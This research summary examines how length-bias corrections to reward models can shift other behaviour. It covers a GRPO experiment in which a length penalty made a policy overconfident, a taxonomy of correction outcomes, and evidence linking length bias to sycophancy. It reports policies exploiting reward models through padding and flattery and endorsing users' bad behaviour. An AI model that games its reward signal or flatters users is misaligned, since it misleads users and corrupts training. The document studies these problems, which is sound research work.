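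### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. The researchers trained it with GRPO, in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt (four here) and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The reward was the score from Skywork's V2 Llama model minus a charge for length:

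$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $\lambda$ at 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. The researchers trained four policies at each of three strengths, for 600 steps each.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
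| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped after "Are you sure?" | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The drop in TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest setting is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval for accuracy of 29% to 52%. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

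The policy became more overconfident under the penalty, mostly because its accuracy fell. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points at the strongest setting. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher stated confidence.

There was also little length bias to correct. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the middle penalty setting reversed that without a clear loss of accuracy. The harm is clear only where the penalty made answers 11% shorter than the starting model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence against heavy length penalties than against mild ones.

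Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty removes hedging, which the reward model already scored low. In *One Bias After Another*'s tests, the same reward model almost always scored a confident wrong answer above one that expressed doubt. A phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" also adds about a dozen tokens, which lowers the score by roughly one more point at the strongest penalty setting. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, a Skywork model scored confident answers lower, but that test used only two pairs.

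This explanation is incomplete. The researchers didn't check whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident answers, or whether the policy refused more often. Dropping a hedge also doesn't explain why the answer would be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one set of prompts, one reward model and one policy, and that a single automated judge graded all the TriviaQA answers.

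### Why a correction can pass its test and still change the policy

Developers usually estimate how much a reward model's score rises with length on a fixed set of answers, then subtract that amount. This removes the length bonus on those answers by construction. But training starts from the policy's own answers, where length may correlate with different features.

In an invented example, a reward model adds 0.2 points for a long answer and 0.2 for a confident one. The test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of length and confidence, but the starting model mostly hedges in its long answers and sounds confident in its short ones. The last two columns show the optimal policy's answers for a $\beta$ of 0.1.

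| Answer | Starting model | Original score | Corrected score | Trained on original | Trained on corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 40% | 0.2 | 0 | 26% | 10% |
| Long, confident | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 48% | 18% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 26% | 70% |

Long and short answers now have the same average score on the test set, and the reward for confidence is still exactly 0.2 points, so the correction passes this test. But after training, 88% of answers are confident with the corrected score, compared with 73% with the original. The length bonus had favored long, hedged answers, and the correction removed it without replacing it.

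If the starting model had written all four kinds of answer equally often, the trained policy would give confident answers 88% of the time with either score, and the correction would change only length. Whether the correction shifts confidence depends on how often the starting model writes each kind, which can't be learned from the test set.

### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original score and one on the corrected score. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature besides the corrected one shifted.

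| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO runs at the strongest setting are classed as harmful substitution because stated confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell. If the rise in confidence were not treated as the shift that matters, the same runs would count as overcorrection.

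Overcorrection has two possible causes. The penalty may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would improve quality, or the feature may carry real information, in which case any penalty does harm. Bu and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

Under these definitions, a shift in another bias can count as substitution whether that bias grows or shrinks. If a length correction also made a policy less sycophantic but left quality unchanged, that would count as substitution, although most developers would welcome it.

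### What a fixed test set can't show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, correction, test set and $\beta$ and differ only in the starting model.

The reward model gives one point per unit for each of three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters. The features are unrelated in the test set, but in a starting model's answers length may correlate with confidence ($\rho_{LC}$) or with quality ($\rho_{LQ}$). When all features follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, removing the length bonus changes the optimal policy's averages by

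$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}.$$

The table sets $\beta$ to 1 for simplicity.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
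| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls in the two middle cases. Reversing the sign doesn't affect the argument.)

If longer answers from the starting model also tend to be better, a policy trained to seek length also gains some quality, which it loses when the length bonus is removed. Removing the bonus improves quality if longer answers tend to be worse. Any test on the fixed answers gives the same results in all four cases, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

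The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but not how often. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues report, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-N and 0.61 with the quality of PPO policies, so fixed tests are informative but far from conclusive.

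The proof also requires test answers that don't come from the starting model. If the answers do come from that model and $\beta$ is known, developers can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces, because the sample contains few of them.

The remedy is to measure quality and every other unwanted feature on the two trained policies themselves. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to identify the outcome, which follows almost directly from the definitions because those measurements define each outcome. However, the assumptions are demanding. Developers must be able to measure true quality, and they need a complete list of unwanted features, none of which duplicates the others. The theory also assumes bounded scores and policies that reach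 the exact optimum. In practice, a clean result shows only that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

The choice of test set can change the correction too. For example, if the length bonus flattens out for long answers, a test set of short answers will lead to a larger penalty than a test set of long ones. In a simulation with a curved bonus, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average length in the test set. The estimated bonus went from +1.0 to −1.4 per unit of length, and the outcome changed from harmful substitution to success with a side effect.

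### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show success by this standard. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the researchers' own tests. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the quality of a policy trained or selected with the correction. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers.

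These counts show what earlier researchers left unmeasured, but they don't show that the twelve apparent improvements had hidden drawbacks. The reported results of the BiasReducer training runs cover length, quality and sycophancy together, so they come closer to the survey's recommendation.

### Two length corrections under best-of-64

The researchers also used the five reward models from *One Bias After Another* to test that study's correction, which removes a length direction, and the local regression that Huang and colleagues proposed. Three of the researchers were among the five people who wrote *One Bias After Another*, so they were testing their own method against a competing one.

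For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 answers, and the reward model selected the one with the highest score. The table shows how local regression changed the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. It also shows the length-adjusted win rate of the selected answers. A win rate below 50% means that the correction made the selection worse.

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate against uncorrected | Correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
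|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.17 → +0.05 | 50.4% | +0.30 → +0.02 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 48.7% | +0.03 → +0.15 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | +0.13 → −0.07 | 50.1% | +0.02 → +0.11 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | +0.07 → −0.14 | 48.2% | −0.01 → +0.13 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 → −0.23 | 51.2% | −0.02 → +0.07 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

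Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

Subtracting a length trend measured across prompts can penalize longer answers even when the reward model has no length bias. In a hypothetical example, answers to a recipe request average 300 words and 2 points, and answers to a question about a date average 100 words and 1 point. Length does not affect scores among answers to the same prompt, but the pooled scores still rise by 0.5 points per 100 words. Subtracting that trend puts a 350-word recipe half a point behind an equally good 250-word one.

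The effects on quality were small, apart from the 3.6-point loss of accuracy for the Allen Institute's model. The researchers used one untuned setting for every reward model and measured no other unwanted features, so the results show a gap between the test and the selection but don't show whether one bias replaced another. In Huang and colleagues' own DPO experiments, the same method raised length-controlled win rates, which suggests that it can still help.

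### Recommended checks

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing every corrected reward model with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, then reporting the change in quality along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria. The same correction can help one starting model and harm another, so they also advise using two from different families, although their own GRPO experiment used only one.

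Other checks require fewer resources. Developers can report the spread of scores before and after the correction, since shrinking every score has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. They can measure the correlation between score and length both within and across prompts. If quality falls, they can repeat the run with weaker versions of the correction to find out whether it was too strong or had removed something useful.

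### The link between length and sycophancy

Correcting a reward model for either length bias or sycophancy could raise or lower the other. Wang and colleagues describe the two as products of a similar dynamic, but they could have a similar origin without rising together.

According to the summary by Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that answers that exploited a reward model through wordiness and answers that exploited it through sycophancy occupied nearly the same region of its internal representations. A detector trained on one kind of answer also recognised the other, and a policy optimised to exploit only one bias also showed more of the other.

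Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite association in 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the post. They were also shorter in six of the eight models when each was analysed separately. When the researchers instead measured sycophancy by each model's separate one-word verdict, they found no reliable link with length.

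Both findings can hold, because one concerns what changes during training and the other compares replies from finished models. Disagreeing with people usually takes more explanation than agreeing with them. Suppose 40% of a policy's replies are endorsements, averaging 700 characters, and the rest are criticisms, averaging 825. Training then adds 200 characters of padding to every reply and raises the share of endorsements to 60%. The average reply grows from 775 to 950 characters as sycophancy rises, but endorsements are still 125 characters shorter than criticisms.

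The two findings suggest that a length penalty could either reduce or increase sycophancy. It might reduce sycophancy if it mainly removes padding and the policy exploits padding and flattery together. But a per-token penalty also favours the shorter reply, which in the Reddit data was more often the endorsement. A difference of 124.5 characters is roughly 30 tokens, which amounts to about 2.5 points at the strongest setting in the GRPO experiment.

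Those GRPO runs showed no significant change in sycophancy. However, they measured whether the policy dropped correct answers when challenged, not whether it endorsed bad behaviour, and the starting model already gave way 65% of the time. The Reddit analysis is observational, and Lamparth and colleagues did not repeat Beigi and colleagues' training experiment, so neither result establishes how a length correction would affect sycophancy in advice.
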